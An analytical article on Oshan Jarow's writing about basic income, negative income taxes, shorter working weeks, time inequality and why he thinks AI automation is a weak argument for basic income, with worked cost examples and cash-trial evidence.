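# Oshan Jarow on basic income, shorter working hours and AI automation

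## Who Oshan Jarow is and what he has written about work

Oshan Jarow writes about economics and the study of consciousness. He worked for Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox, until 10 January 2025. Before and after that job, he published his own essays and newsletter under the name Musing Mind. He thinks people's livelihoods should depend less on holding a job, and has argued for unconditional cash payments, shorter working hours and stronger unions. Contrary to much of the technology industry, he has also argued that AI is a poor reason to adopt a basic income.

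### Career and writings

Jarow has a degree in economics and philosophy, according to National Observer's author biography, *Oshan Jarow*. As a student he looked for a connection between economic conditions and inner experience, but his department offered little on it. In *The Capitalist Production of Consciousness*, Jarow (2020) recalls finding literature on the subject after graduating, in second-hand bookshops during a long stay in Asia. It included work by the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxists who held that capitalism shapes people's minds.

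He went on to host the Musing Mind podcast, which he describes as a blend of contemplative practice and cultural theory (Jarow, 2023). He also co-founded the Library of Economic Possibility, an online knowledge base on economic policies. *Oshan Jarow*, a Product Hunt profile he wrote himself, lists him as a fellow at Future Perfect, where he later became a staff writer.

Jarow treats economics and consciousness as one subject. In *Mind Matters*, an issue of his newsletter, he calls basic income a "psychedelic intervention", meaning a policy that changes the kinds of consciousness a society produces. He told the podcast host Paul Millerd that economic insecurity keeps people from experiencing how strange and wonderful the world is. So when he writes about work, he judges a policy by what it does to people's time and attention as well as to their income. His Vox articles are more conventional,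 with trial results, cost estimates and interviews. Most of them are not about work. Prowly's *Oshan Jarow*, an entry in a database of journalists, lists more recent pieces on meditation and psychedelic drugs than on economics.

These are the pieces that matter for his views on work:

- *A Leisurely Revolution* (2019), Musing Mind, 12 March 2019: an early essay on free time, which starts from a day he spent alone with no obligations.
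- *The Capitalist Production of Consciousness*, Musing Mind, 1 May 2020: a book-length essay on basic income as a way to free time from the need to earn.
- *Against Time Inequality* (2020), Musing Mind, 2 August 2020: on unequal ownership of time as a form of inequality in its own right.
- *Why stop at the four-day workweek?*, Vox, 10 October 2023: on shorter hours and the power of workers to demand them.
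- *Basic income is less radical than you think*, Vox, from his time on the staff: on what realistic proposals would do to incomes and taxes.
- An article on the 32-hour working week, Vox, March 2024.
- *Artificial intelligence isn't a good argument for basic income* (2024), Vox, 22 July 2024: his one article on AI and livelihoods.

Other writers have continued to cover AI and jobs for Vox since he left, in articles such as *4 reasons why AI (probably) won't take your job* (2026).

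### The common claim and the policies behind it

In October 2023, Jarow gave his plainest statement of the claim that these pieces share. He wrote that guaranteed income, universal health care and baby bonds (savings that the state sets aside for each child) would give workers more say over their time by "making their basic needs less dependent on having a paycheck". He objects to jobs that people take because the alternative is eviction or hunger. He grants that many Americans love their jobs, and he does not object to someone working 40 hours a week by choice.

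Writers often use the names of these policies loosely. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or income test. Guaranteed income is the broader term for any policy that sets a floor under people's income, whether it pays everyone or only those below the floor.

A negative income tax (NIT) is a guaranteed income that pays most to people with no earnings and shrinks at a set rate as earnings rise. If the guarantee is G and the rate is t, a person with earnings E receives G − tE, until the payment reaches zero. With a guarantee of $10,000 and a rate of 50 percent, someone with no earnings receives $10,000, someone who earns $8,000 receives $6,000, and someone who earns $20,000 or more receives nothing.

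Social insurance covers public programmes that pay people when they lose earnings. The standard example is unemployment insurance. *Rethinking Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Benefits* (Nunn and Ratner, 2019) describes it as protection against the risk of job loss. In the United States, employers finance it through taxes that depend on their record of layoffs. Workers generally qualify by losing a job, whereas a UBI or an NIT also reaches people who have never found one. This difference would matter a good deal if AI prevented people from getting a first job instead of ending existing jobs.

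### Three versions of the claim

"Less dependent on a job" can mean several things, and Jarow has at different times meant each of them.

The most modest version is an income floor alongside work. People keep earning wages, and a public payment keeps everyone's income above a set level. Jarow defends this version in both of his Vox articles on basic income. He expects it to reduce poverty, raise taxes and otherwise leave the economy much as it was. People would depend less on their jobs for a living. A parent could turn down a bad shift or work a few hours less each week, but could not live on the payment alone.

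A more demanding version is less work for everyone, in which people still live on wages but earn them in fewer hours. Jarow supports a four-day week based on a formula that campaigners call 100-80-100, meaning full pay for 80 percent of the time with no loss of output. He adds that workers need enough power to win such terms from unwilling employers. He would leave anyone free to keep a full week, so he is asking for the option of less work. This version reduces how much of life a job takes up, but it assumes that most people have a job.

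The most far-reaching idea is an economy in which few people need jobs. Writers use "post-work" for the view that paid employment should stop being the centre of life and the main source of income. Jarow comes closest to this view in the 2020 essay, where he treats UBI as a first step towards common ownership of the time that technology frees. In July 2024 he gave it only one sentence, wondering whether a more democratic economy might at last break the "iron cage" of compulsory employment.

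Evidence for one of these versions does not apply to the others. If people who receive $1,000 a month keep working almost as much as before, that is a good sign for an income floor. But it provides very little evidence about how people would live, or who would pay them, in an economy with few wages to supplement.

### What he says about AI and automation

For most of his career, Jarow hardly mentioned AI when he wrote about work. When he discusses digital capitalism in the 2020 essay, he describes machine-learning algorithms as tools for turning people's attention into profit. In that passage he is concerned with their effect on leisure and does not discuss employment.

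Jarow discusses AI and automation in only one sentence of his article on the four-day week. He writes that rapid progress in both, together with the disruption of the pandemic, is reviving the hope that economic progress could bring more leisure. The word "automation" appears once more, in the title of a book by Aaron Benanav, a sociologist he interviewed. Jarow's article on why basic income is less radical than people think does not mention AI.

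In his March 2024 article on the 32-hour week, Jarow mentions AI once, in a closing list of forces that are changing the century, and cites a critic's warning about automation. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a Senate bill to lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32, as Rep. Mark Takano's office announced in *Rep. Takano's Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act Gains Senate Companion Bill* (2024). The bill's sponsors have since linked shorter hours to AI more directly than Jarow did. In *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from Sanders's office, they present shorter hours as a way for workers to share in the gains from AI.

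Unlike the others, Jarow's July 2024 article is about AI. He wrote it in response to the first results from a large cash trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that had received $24 million from OpenAI's nonprofit and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. From November 2020 to October 2023, the researchers paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group. Jarow calls the trial a basic income experiment, but it was closer to a guaranteed income because the researchers enrolled only people aged 21 to 40 with low and moderate incomes.

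Altman had warned for years that AI would eliminate jobs and concentrate wealth, and that basic income would become necessary. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have taken a similar view. Jarow admits he is conflicted about such allies. He concedes that fear of AI creates more enthusiasm for basic income than the evidence does, and cites Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, which Yang built around UBI as a response to automation. He still wants the movement to stop linking basic income to AI, for two main reasons.

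One of Jarow's arguments is political. If advocates base their case for basic income on a coming wave of unemployment and it does not come, public support will fall. He argues that they don't need to take that risk, because the case for cash as a remedy for poverty would be just as strong if AI never advanced again. He offers little evidence that public opinion would react this way. The one campaign he cites, Yang's, shows that linking basic income to automation can attract attention.

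His other reason is the size of the payments, and it bears more directly on AI. Citing the MIT Living Wage Calculator, he puts the living wage for an American family of four at about $104,000 a year. Payments on the scale of the OpenResearch trial come to $12,000 a person, or $48,000 for the family if each child also receives the full amount, which most proposals do not include. With payments to the two adults only, the family would have $24,000, less than a quarter of what it needs. Jarow concludes that no realistic guaranteed income could replace wages altogether. If AI did take most jobs, the policy that technology leaders recommend would fall far short, and he wants people to ask what would work better.

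He names some candidates without choosing among them. One is Altman's proposal for a public fund, financed by taxes on AI companies and land, in which every citizen would hold an equal share and receive a dividend that rises and falls with the fund's value. Jarow describes this as a form of UBI that gives up the promise to end poverty in order to keep pace with runaway growth. He also mentions job guarantees, under which the state offers work to anyone who wants it, and more democratic control of the economy and of whatever work remains. The fund exposes a limit in his arithmetic, because a payment of $12,000 is a figure for the economy of 2024. A country that AI had made much richer could perhaps afford more, provided it could tax the gains.

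Jarow does not forecast whether AI will take most jobs. In July 2024 he thought it might flop (it has not), become one more new technology, or transform the economy.

### AI and employment in late 2026

The measured effects of AI on employment are still small, but some people continue to forecast large ones. Newport, in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, recalls that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will be automated. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI said in February 2026 that AI would match people on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Newport adds that some AI leaders have since moved away from such predictions. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee minority staff, estimates that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Several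 guests on the podcast behind Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, including the labour economist Kathryn Ann Edwards, doubted that job losses on this scale would happen, while the former Meta executive Clara Shih expected AI to eliminate entry-level jobs soon. Layoff announcements are weak evidence, since an expert interviewed by Vox suspects that some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and that others cut staff before the technology can do the work. Research also lags behind the technology. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), published in July, examines what happened to occupations only up to 2024. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes the disagreement to uncertainty about how soon AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how quickly new jobs will replace the old.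 Given this uncertainty, Tawil advises governments to collect better data and to try out retraining and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job.

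## Free time as the aim of economic progress

In May 2020, Jarow set out the philosophy behind his support for basic income in *The Capitalist Production of Consciousness*. He judges economic progress by how much control ordinary people gain over their time. His argument has four steps:

1. An economy shapes the minds of the people who live in it.
2. People who need a wage to survive can live only in ways that earn one.
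3. Technical progress reduces the work needed to meet people's needs, but most people do not control the time it saves.
4. An unconditional income would give everyone control of some of that time.

Jarow calls the time people would gain "decommodified", meaning they would not need to sell it or use it to earn a living. He makes a good case that needing a wage limits people's choices, but offers little evidence that it determines how they think.

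### How an economy shapes the mind

Users of psychedelic drugs say that a trip depends on "set and setting", a person's state of mind and surroundings. Jarow thinks ordinary consciousness also depends on both. In his view, the economy determines which habits of mind help people survive, and people develop those habits, which in time come to feel normal. He argues that the struggle to meet material needs, which he calls "the economic problem" after the economist John Maynard Keynes, has shaped consciousness in every society so far.

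He thinks capitalism went further in the twentieth century. In the 1920s Edward Bernays, a nephew of Sigmund Freud, taught companies to appeal to unconscious desires. Governments loosened controls on capital in the 1970s, and digital media later made attention itself a source of profit. Jarow takes his view of capitalism's effect on the mind from the Frankfurt School, but complains that its members proposed almost nothing to change what they condemned. He also presents one of them, Theodor Adorno, as conceding to the free-market economist Milton Friedman that capitalism offers freedom of choice, though only among things that are always the same. But the line comes from a passage about mass culture in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Adorno and Max Horkheimer wrote in the 1940s, well before Friedman became known as a defender of free markets.

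Jarow supports this step mostly with quotations from theorists, but he also cites two sets of data. Anne Case and Angus Deaton found that suicide trends differ sharply between Americans with and without a college degree, and a 2013 Nielsen report found that better-educated people watch less television. Both findings are correlations. Because education is also correlated with income, health and type of job, the findings are consistent with the view that hardship harms people, but they don't show which part of hardship does the harm. They also measure behaviour, whereas his claim is about consciousness. A cash trial that tracked attention and mood could test part of that claim.

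The strong version of the claim also weakens his remedy. If companies profit from people's attention at every hour, as he says, someone who works less because of a basic income may spend more time on the same apps, since the payment removes the need to earn but not the advertising. Jarow needs only a weaker claim, which he makes in *UBI & the Capitalist Production of Consciousness*, the issue of the Mind Matters newsletter that announced the essay. He writes there that economic insecurity is part of how life feels, and that people who have less of it will experiment more.

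### The power to refuse a job

For the second step, Jarow relies on the political philosopher Karl Widerquist, whose argument he reports accurately. Economists often defend markets by saying that trade is voluntary, but a trade is voluntary only if both sides can refuse it. Widerquist calls this freedom "the power to say no". A person with no land or savings can turn down one employer but not all of them, because food and shelter cost money. When some land was still unclaimed, people could at least in principle live off it. Now that all land is owned, Widerquist concludes, society must either unconditionally give everyone the means to live or stop defending markets as voluntary.

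Jarow also draws on the philosopher Martin Hägglund's reply to Friedrich Hayek, an economist who inspired much free-market policy. Hayek regarded people as free if nobody coerced them. Hägglund argues that freedom also requires the ability to take part in deciding what form of life one leads. Jarow then concludes that if nobody had to sell their labour to survive, people would make only the trades they wanted, and markets would work more as economists describe them. Jarow calls this conclusion, which a defender of markets could accept, the paradox of markets.

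The size of the payment is a problem for this argument. Jarow says that a payment below the poverty line, which was $12,490 a year for one person in 2019, does not make trade voluntary. Yet later in the essay, answering the charge of free riding, he says that the same sum is hardly a living wage for even the most ascetic, so most people would keep working. In August 2020, he conceded that people with only about $13,000 and free health care would not yet have a real choice. A payment of this size is still worth having because it lets someone leave a bad job and wait for a better one, but it does not meet Widerquist's condition. People who share costs would come closer to meeting it. Jarow suggests that groups could pool their payments, and four adults in one house would have about $50,000.

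### Who controls the time that progress saves

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the political economist Henry George asked why poverty persisted while production grew. Part of his answer was "association in equality", which he called the law of human progress. Association means people cooperate peacefully in large numbers, and equality keeps them from wasting their energy on conflict. Jarow interprets equality as equal access to what earlier generations achieved. The less energy people need to gain that access, the more they can put into further progress.

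George describes the advances of one generation as the common property of the next, but he is referring to inherited knowledge, language and customs. As for material wealth, he wanted common ownership only of land. He thought people were entitled to keep what they produced, and proposed replacing all other taxes with a tax on the value of land. The idea that free time is common property comes from Hägglund, who develops it from Karl Marx.

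Marx distinguished a realm of necessity, in which people do what survival requires, from a realm of freedom beyond it, and thought people needed a shorter working day to enter the second. If a factory that once needed eight hours to make its daily output now needs six, the owner can send everyone home two hours early or keep them for eight hours and sell more. Only the longer day adds to profit, so the owner has a reason to choose it. Jarow thinks this helps explain why Keynes's 1930 forecast of a 15-hour week did not come true.

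Jarow overstates the point when he says that capital always reclaims the time that technology saves. By his own later figures, the average American working week fell from 75 hours in 1800 to 50 in 1929 and 37 in 1938, all under capitalism, though the Great Depression contributed to the drop to 37. He acknowledges that unions won some of this time for workers. So employers have a reason to keep the time, but whether they succeed depends on how much power workers have.

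In *Against Time Inequality*, Jarow asks why the decline in working hours stopped, and draws his answer from the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt. From about 1830 to 1930, many Americans saw more leisure for everyone as the chief reward of economic progress. The New Deal replaced this goal with full-time jobs for all, and unions put higher wages ahead of shorter hours. By the 1960s, prominent writers had begun to fear leisure. In 1964, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted that automation would spread a disease of boredom. Hunnicutt calls the change a "nationwide amnesia", and Jarow credits him with showing that cultural forces brought it about.

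The sociologist Aaron Benanav attributes the same history to bargaining conditions. In Maxwell School's *Benanav Speaks With the Washington Post About the Four-Day Workweek* (2024), he points out that most cuts in hours came through collective bargaining, which rising unemployment and foreign competition made much harder in the 1970s. His account fits that decade better than Hunnicutt's does, but it fits the 1950s less well, because American unions were strong then and the standard week still stayed at about 40 hours. If Hunnicutt is right, reformers need to revive an old ideal, and essays like Jarow's could help, but if Benanav is right, reviving it will achieve little until workers regain the bargaining power to demand shorter hours.

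Benanav has since argued for planning a different economy in detail. Marx declined to write recipes for "the cookshops of the future", and socialists have often cited him to avoid the subject. The introduction to *Yes, Let's Talk About the Cookshops of the Future* (2026), a Jacobin interview with Benanav, argues that a postcapitalist economy will remain a distant dream unless people work out how it might run. Jarow had made much the same complaint about the Frankfurt School, and he answers it with policies and estimates of their cost.

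### What a basic income would give back

According to Mind Matters, unconditional income "functions as decommodified time" in a market society. A worker on $15 an hour takes about 833 hours to earn $12,490 before tax, or 16 hours a week over a year. A worker on $50 an hour takes 250 hours, or less than five a week. An equal payment would therefore buy back more time for low-paid workers, as Jarow's argument requires. They could take that time only if their employers offered shorter hours or if they could live between jobs on what they had.

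Hägglund, whose account of the problem Jarow adopts, rejects basic income. He argues that its supporters want to change how capitalism distributes wealth but not how it produces and measures it. The payments depend on taxing an economy organised around profit, so the tax base would shrink if enough people used their free time to leave that economy. He would measure wealth by the free time available to society and put production under collective ownership. Jarow admits that there is an "inherent limit" to how far redistribution can free people's time. For steps beyond basic income, he turns to the economist Thomas Piketty, who proposes steep wealth taxes and codetermination, the right of workers to elect voting members of a company's board.

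Another critic on the left, the sociologist Daniel Zamora, calls basic income a capitulation to the free market. In the essay, Jarow credits him with the line that "an affordable UBI is inadequate, and an adequate UBI is unaffordable", but in a policy paper published alongside it, he attributes the thought to Luke Martinelli. Zamora later wrote a history of basic income with Anton Jäger. The Nation's review of the book, *Why These Leftists Oppose Free Money*, lists supporters as far apart as Friedman and Martin Luther King Jr. Jarow replies that everything depends on the amount and the funding. Friedman wanted a negative income tax to replace other welfare programmes, whereas Jarow wants payments that add to most of them. His answer is reasonable, but it means his argument supports only a generous scheme.

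Zamora also asks who would do unpleasant jobs if people could refuse them. In the policy paper, Jarow cites a 1986 article by the philosophers Philippe Van Parijs and Robert van der Veen, who expected employers to raise wages for such work and look for ways to reduce it. Jarow adds that employers will automate the work once workers cost more than machines. On this view, basic income leads to automation, whereas technology leaders usually present it as a response to automation. Jarow regarded fear of automation as the weakest basis for a UBI four years before he made that case about AI in Vox. He thought power mainly determines who gains from automation, and he recommended codetermination because it would give workers a vote on how companies use the gains.

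### Time inequality

By August 2020, Jarow had begun writing about ownership as well as income. He defines time ownership as how much people decide what to do with their time, and compares it to owning shares in a company. Nobody owns all of their time, since everyone has to eat and sleep, but a person can hold a controlling interest. Time inequality is the difference in how much of this control people have.

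Jarow compares two invented graduates. Jada's parents put $130,000 into a fund when she is born. At 9 percent a year, it grows to $865,000 by the time she is 22 and then yields about $78,000 a year. If she takes a job, she can leave it whenever she likes. Marcus, a janitor's son, finishes college with $20,000 of debt and has to take whatever work covers his bills. Jarow concludes that wealth gives people more control than wages do, because an owner receives money without giving up time for it.

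He therefore adds baby bonds, dividends from public funds and codetermination to basic income and universal health care. In his most generous version, a wealth tax raises $250 billion a year to give each newborn American $67,000. At 6 percent a year, this grows to about $228,000 by age 21. He does not adjust this figure for inflation. If prices rose by 2.5 percent a year, it would be worth about $136,000 in the prices of the child's birth year.

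Other writers had treated time as a matter of justice before Jarow. In *Tertiary time* (2013), the economist Guy Standing described unequal control of time as an injustice in service economies. In *Freeing Time* (2023), the political philosopher Julie Rose argues that people are entitled to time beyond paid work, care and household labour, on terms they can rely on, because they need it to use their basic liberties. According to a WGBH summary of her book *Free Time*, she also holds that a fair distribution of income and wealth does not guarantee a fair distribution of free time.

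This is a serious challenge to Jarow, because his remedies mostly give people money. A single parent with a basic income may still have no free evenings, and a shop worker whose shifts change every week cannot plan around them. Child care and predictable schedules might help them more than cash would.

Rose and Jarow also differ in what they measure. Rose measures the hours left over from necessities, while Jarow looks at why people do what they do. A lawyer who chooses to work 60 hours a week and enjoys it has little free time in Rose's sense but a good deal of time ownership in Jarow's. Jarow needs this kind of measure because he reports that the best-off Americans now work longer hours than the poorest, so a count of hours alone would show the rich as the ones short of time. But motives are hard to measure, and he cites no survey to support his claim that outside demands dominate most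 Americans' lives.

### Whether the payment is something for nothing

Many people think that those who share in what others produce should contribute something if they can. A basic income breaks this rule because it also pays people who could work but choose not to. One of Jarow's several replies is that markets fail to pay for much useful activity, such as raising children or early scientific research. This is true, but it supports paying parents and researchers, and the objection is about people who are neither.

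His more ambitious reply treats the payment as a dividend on common wealth. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has shown that publicly funded research produced much of the technology in the iPhone, although private owners collect the profits. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays every resident a yearly dividend, on the principle that the oil belongs to them all. Few people accuse Alaskans of free riding for accepting it.

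George's argument for common property in land, that nobody made the land, supports a dividend of this kind but not a large one. Alaska has usually paid between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The highest recent estimate Jarow cites for revenue from a national land tax is $750 billion a year, or about $2,900 for each American adult. A payment at the poverty line, with half the amount for children, would cost $3.6 trillion before any of it came back in taxes. An estimate from 1985 implies that a full land tax could cover all of this, but Jarow calls the lower figures more sober. Most of the money would therefore have to come from other taxes, including taxes on earnings, which George thought belonged to the people who earned them.

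Jarow could answer that earnings also depend on inherited knowledge, so nobody produces an income alone. That is a fair reason to tax high incomes, but it doesn't establish what share of an income comes from inherited knowledge, or why society should distribute that share as unconditional cash instead of spending it on schools.

Widerquist's argument is a better defence. If property law bars people from land they could otherwise have lived on, the owners owe them compensation, and the payment provides it. Recipients have already given something up by respecting other people's property, so they are not getting "something for nothing", and nobody has to prove that their free time is useful. The argument also suggests that the payment should be enough to live on, although Jarow's own figure is lower.

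### Whether people want freedom from work

In 2026 Paul Millerd, the podcast host who had interviewed Jarow about basic income, argued that people love work. If so, a policy that aims to free them from work may seem to misjudge what they want.

Jarow can accept much of this, since he objects only to compulsion. People may love their work and still fear what would happen if they lost it. Jada is free to work as hard as anyone. Jarow quotes George's view that people would go on building and inventing even after poverty had disappeared, because they would still have desires.

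Millerd's point is a stronger objection to the history of leisure. Jarow cites the journalist Derek Thompson, whose term "workism" means looking to work for identity. Like Hunnicutt, Jarow thinks Americans fell into this habit when they forgot an older ideal. But some of them may have preferred higher pay, or liked the status and company that a job provides. Cash would replace the pay, but people would have to find status and company elsewhere.

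Keynes worried more about free time than Jarow's use of him suggests. Jarow quotes his remark that solving the economic problem would deprive mankind of "its traditional purpose", and treats it as an invitation to design new purposes. In the same 1930 essay, Keynes wrote that he dreaded how ordinary people would have to change their habits within a few decades. Jarow answers that human nature adapts to its conditions. He cites the psychologist Peter Gray, who links the decline of children's free play since 1955 to a weaker ability to direct their own activity. If that ability depends on practice, people would find a gradual increase in free time much easier to use than a sudden one.

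## Basic income as a moderate reform

In *Basic income is less radical than you think*, a Vox article on the policy's likely effects, Jarow drops most of the language of the 2020 essay. He compares UBI to a Rorschach test. Some people see a route to communism and others a way to demolish the welfare state, because the name doesn't specify the size of the payment or who pays for it. Before judging a scheme, Jarow wants to know how much it pays and to whom, which taxes finance it, and what happens to the rest of the welfare state.

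### What realistic designs would do

Jarow thinks that most proposals that specify these details would have modest effects. The poorest would gain, people in the middle would pay about as much in new taxes as they received, and those at the top would lose a little. His main evidence is the economist William Gale's estimate of the effects of combining a 10 percent value-added tax (a tax on consumption) with a basic income of $2,500 for a single person and about $5,200 for a family of four. After-tax income would rise by about 17 percent for the poorest fifth of Americans and 5 percent for the next fifth. It would barely change for the middle fifth and would fall modestly for everyone above them.

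Gale's payment is only about $208 a month for a single person. Jarow warns in the same article that $250 a month and $1,200 a month are very different policies, so Gale's figures can't show that the larger payment would be moderate. A UBI of $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it. Jarow replies that this would only bring federal spending, as a share of the economy, to about the level of France or Scandinavia. He also cites economic models from the left-leaning Levy Institute and the more centrist Penn Wharton Budget Model. Both predict that a tax-funded UBI would change output and employment by a few percentage points at most.

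Jarow rejects a "pure UBI", which would replace all other welfare. This would make the most disadvantaged people worse off by taking money from those with particular needs and spreading it over everyone. The OECD has estimated that a budget-neutral basic income would pay a British adult only about £230 a month.

### What changed after 2020

In May 2020, Jarow complained that treating UBI as only a remedy for poverty was like using an iPhone only for phone calls. He hoped that a payment at the poverty line might create the first society in history that people joined voluntarily, and that they would try out new ways of living in the time they no longer had to sell. Later, at Vox, he called UBI "just an effective anti-poverty policy".

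In the essay, Jarow doubted that Congress would pass a full UBI, so he proposed starting with a "modernized NIT" (negative income tax). It would pay individuals every month, supplement most other welfare and be funded by taxes on capital as well as wages. Governments could then see how people responded before going further.

Jarow worked out the cost of a negative income tax in *A Negative Income Tax for the 21st Century* (2020). An adult with no earnings would receive $13,000 a year, and the payment would shrink by 33 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at $39,393. He estimated the cost at $855 billion a year but proposed ways to fund $1.09 trillion, the highest of the estimates he compared. Of this, $346 billion would come from cuts to existing programmes, tax breaks and defence, and $744 billion from new taxes.

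Jarow's plan leaves out children. He calls a separate payment for them vital but does not design one. To help fund the NIT, he would abolish food aid and the tax credit for low-paid workers. A single parent on low wages gains a good deal from both, and could end up poorer if the payment for children were small or late.

Between 2020 and the Vox article, Jarow's expectations of basic income changed more than his policy did. He still wants cash to supplement other welfare and still thinks an NIT can do much the same as a UBI. But he no longer expects either to transform how people live, and he suggests that readers who want radical change should "dream bigger". His figures had always supported these lower expectations, since he admitted in 2020 that people could hardly live on a poverty-line payment. He welcomes presenting basic income as a moderate reform because a moderate policy has a better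 chance of passing.

### Gross cost and net cost

A small example shows why a UBI can cost much less than its total payments suggest. Three people earn $0, $30,000 and $60,000. The government pays each of them $12,000 and taxes all earnings at 40 percent.

- The person with no earnings pays no tax and gains $12,000.
- The middle earner pays $12,000 in tax and receives $12,000, so nothing changes.
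- The top earner pays $24,000 and receives $12,000, a loss of $12,000.

The gross cost is $36,000, which is also what the tax raises. But only $12,000 of that moves from one person to another. The remaining $24,000 goes back to the people who paid it.

An NIT can produce the same result. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 and shrinks by 40 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at $30,000. The person with no earnings receives $12,000 and the middle earner receives nothing. A 40 percent tax on earnings above $30,000 takes $12,000 from the top earner. The government now pays out $12,000 instead of $36,000, yet all three end up with the same incomes and still keep 60 cents of each extra dollar they earn.

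Jarow relies on this equivalence in the Vox article. He cites a 2021 proposal for an NIT that would guarantee $12,500 to each adult and $4,500 to each child. It would cost $876 billion a year, compared with $3 trillion for a UBI of similar size. The NIT may be easier to get through Congress because it costs less, but it would be harder to run because officials would have to adjust monthly payments as incomes changed. It would also weaken the reward for work. A couple without children would lose the whole $25,000 as their income rose from $15,000 to $70,000, which is about 45 cents of each extra dollar before other taxes.

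Estimates of the net cost of a UBI vary widely. For one with a gross cost of $3.42 trillion, Widerquist estimated a net cost of $539 billion. Jarow also cites estimates of $900 billion and $1.69 trillion for similar schemes. He then overlooks the difference between gross and net cost when he compares UBI with its alternatives. He says that the gross budget of $3.6 trillion could instead pay for universal health care and an NIT, with more than $1 trillion left over. But under a UBI, much of that money would go back to the taxpayers who supplied it. If the government spent it on health care, they would pay the higher taxes without receiving the cash.

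### When automation removes a wage

Jarow did not base his case on automation, but some supporters of basic income now give automation more weight. In *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), published by BIEN, an international network of supporters, an advocate argues that the case for basic income never depended on a forecast about jobs, but that AI is now a separate reason to act sooner. If so, the source of the money matters more than before.

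Suppose the middle earner in the example loses their job to a machine. If their $30,000 wage disappears from the economy, only $60,000 of income remains, and the tax must rise to 60 percent to raise the same $36,000. If the $30,000 instead becomes profit for the top earner and the government taxes profit like wages, total income is still $90,000 and a 40 percent tax is enough.

| | Tax rate | Person with no earnings | Middle earner | Top earner | Net transfer |
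|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40% | $12,000 | $30,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| The wage disappears | 60% | $12,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| The wage becomes taxed profit | 40% | $12,000 | $12,000 | $66,000 | $24,000 |

The figures for the three people are their incomes after tax and the payment. If the government taxed only wages, the rate would have to rise to 60 percent even if the money still existed as profit. If the machine were productive enough to earn a profit of $60,000, the rate of a tax on all income could fall to 30 percent.

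Even when 40 percent is enough, the displaced worker's income falls from $30,000 to $12,000. Raising everyone's payment to $30,000 would make up the loss, but it would cost $90,000, which is all the income in the economy. Paying $30,000 to the displaced worker and $12,000 to the person who never had earnings would cost $42,000, or 47 percent of the top earner's income, and leave the top earner with the same $48,000 as before. Unemployment insurance also pays people according to what they have lost.

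Automation also weakens Jarow's point about net cost. Before the job loss, a third of the gross cost moved between people. Afterwards two-thirds does, because fewer people pay taxes that offset the payment they receive. An NIT's budget would double. If a few owners received nearly all income, the net cost of a UBI would be close to its gross cost. In an April 2026 debate in Semafor, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute objected that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. Jarow's distinction between gross and net cost is a good answer to that objection today, but it would be a poor one in an economy with few wage earners.

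As Jarow argued in July 2024, a payment that replaced wages would also need to be far larger than those in current proposals. The living wage he cited for a family of four comes to $26,000 a person. On Bourne's figures, paying everyone that amount would cost about $8 trillion a year, more than the entire federal budget. Elon Musk accepts that a basic payment would not be enough. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" and said it would not cause inflation, because AI would increase the supply of goods faster than the supply of money. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepts that AI will push prices down, but argues that this does not make a universal income wise. Musk's argument also leaves out the tax needed to fund the payments. Cheap goods would help people without wages only if the government could collect enough from the machines'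 owners.

Funding for a basic income can depend heavily on wages. In 2016, Swiss voters rejected a basic income that campaigners had suggested setting at 2,500 francs a month for each adult. The government estimated the cost at 208 billion francs a year and expected to recover 128 billion by deducting up to 2,500 francs a month from people's earnings. More than 60 percent of the funding would therefore have been lost if the jobs had disappeared.

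Jarow anticipated part of this problem. He wrote in 2020 that a UBI funded mainly by income taxes would lose funding if taxable wages shrank, and that taxes on land, wealth, carbon, consumption and capital gains would make it less dependent on wages. He was thinking of people who chose to work less, but the same taxes would also help if machines took their jobs. A VAT would work less well than some of the others because it reaches profits only when their owners spend them. Jarow also considered the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman's proposal for a national income tax, which would take 6 percent of all income from work and capital and raise an estimated $1.2 trillion a year. It would reach profits directly, though Jarow warns that companies would try to move them abroad.

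### Whether cash makes people idle

Many critics expect people to stop working if the government pays them unconditionally. Jarow replied in 2020 that how people spend their time is their own business, and that the idea of idle recipients was "in direct conflict with empirical studies". Later evidence supports him in that the payments reduce work only slightly, but he was wrong to suggest that they have no effect.

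The OpenResearch trial, which compared payments of $1,000 and $50 a month over three years, provides some of the best evidence. The researchers randomly assigned people in Illinois and Texas to the two groups, and the larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent. They combined surveys with employers' records and time diaries on a phone app, and 96 percent of participants answered the final survey.

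The September 2025 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) again found that recipients worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut back by about as much. Participation in work fell by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients' income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year. The first version, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), reported smaller drops of 2.0 points and $1,500. The effects also grew over the three years. But most people who had jobs kept them, and earnings and hours fell by only about 5 to 6 percent.

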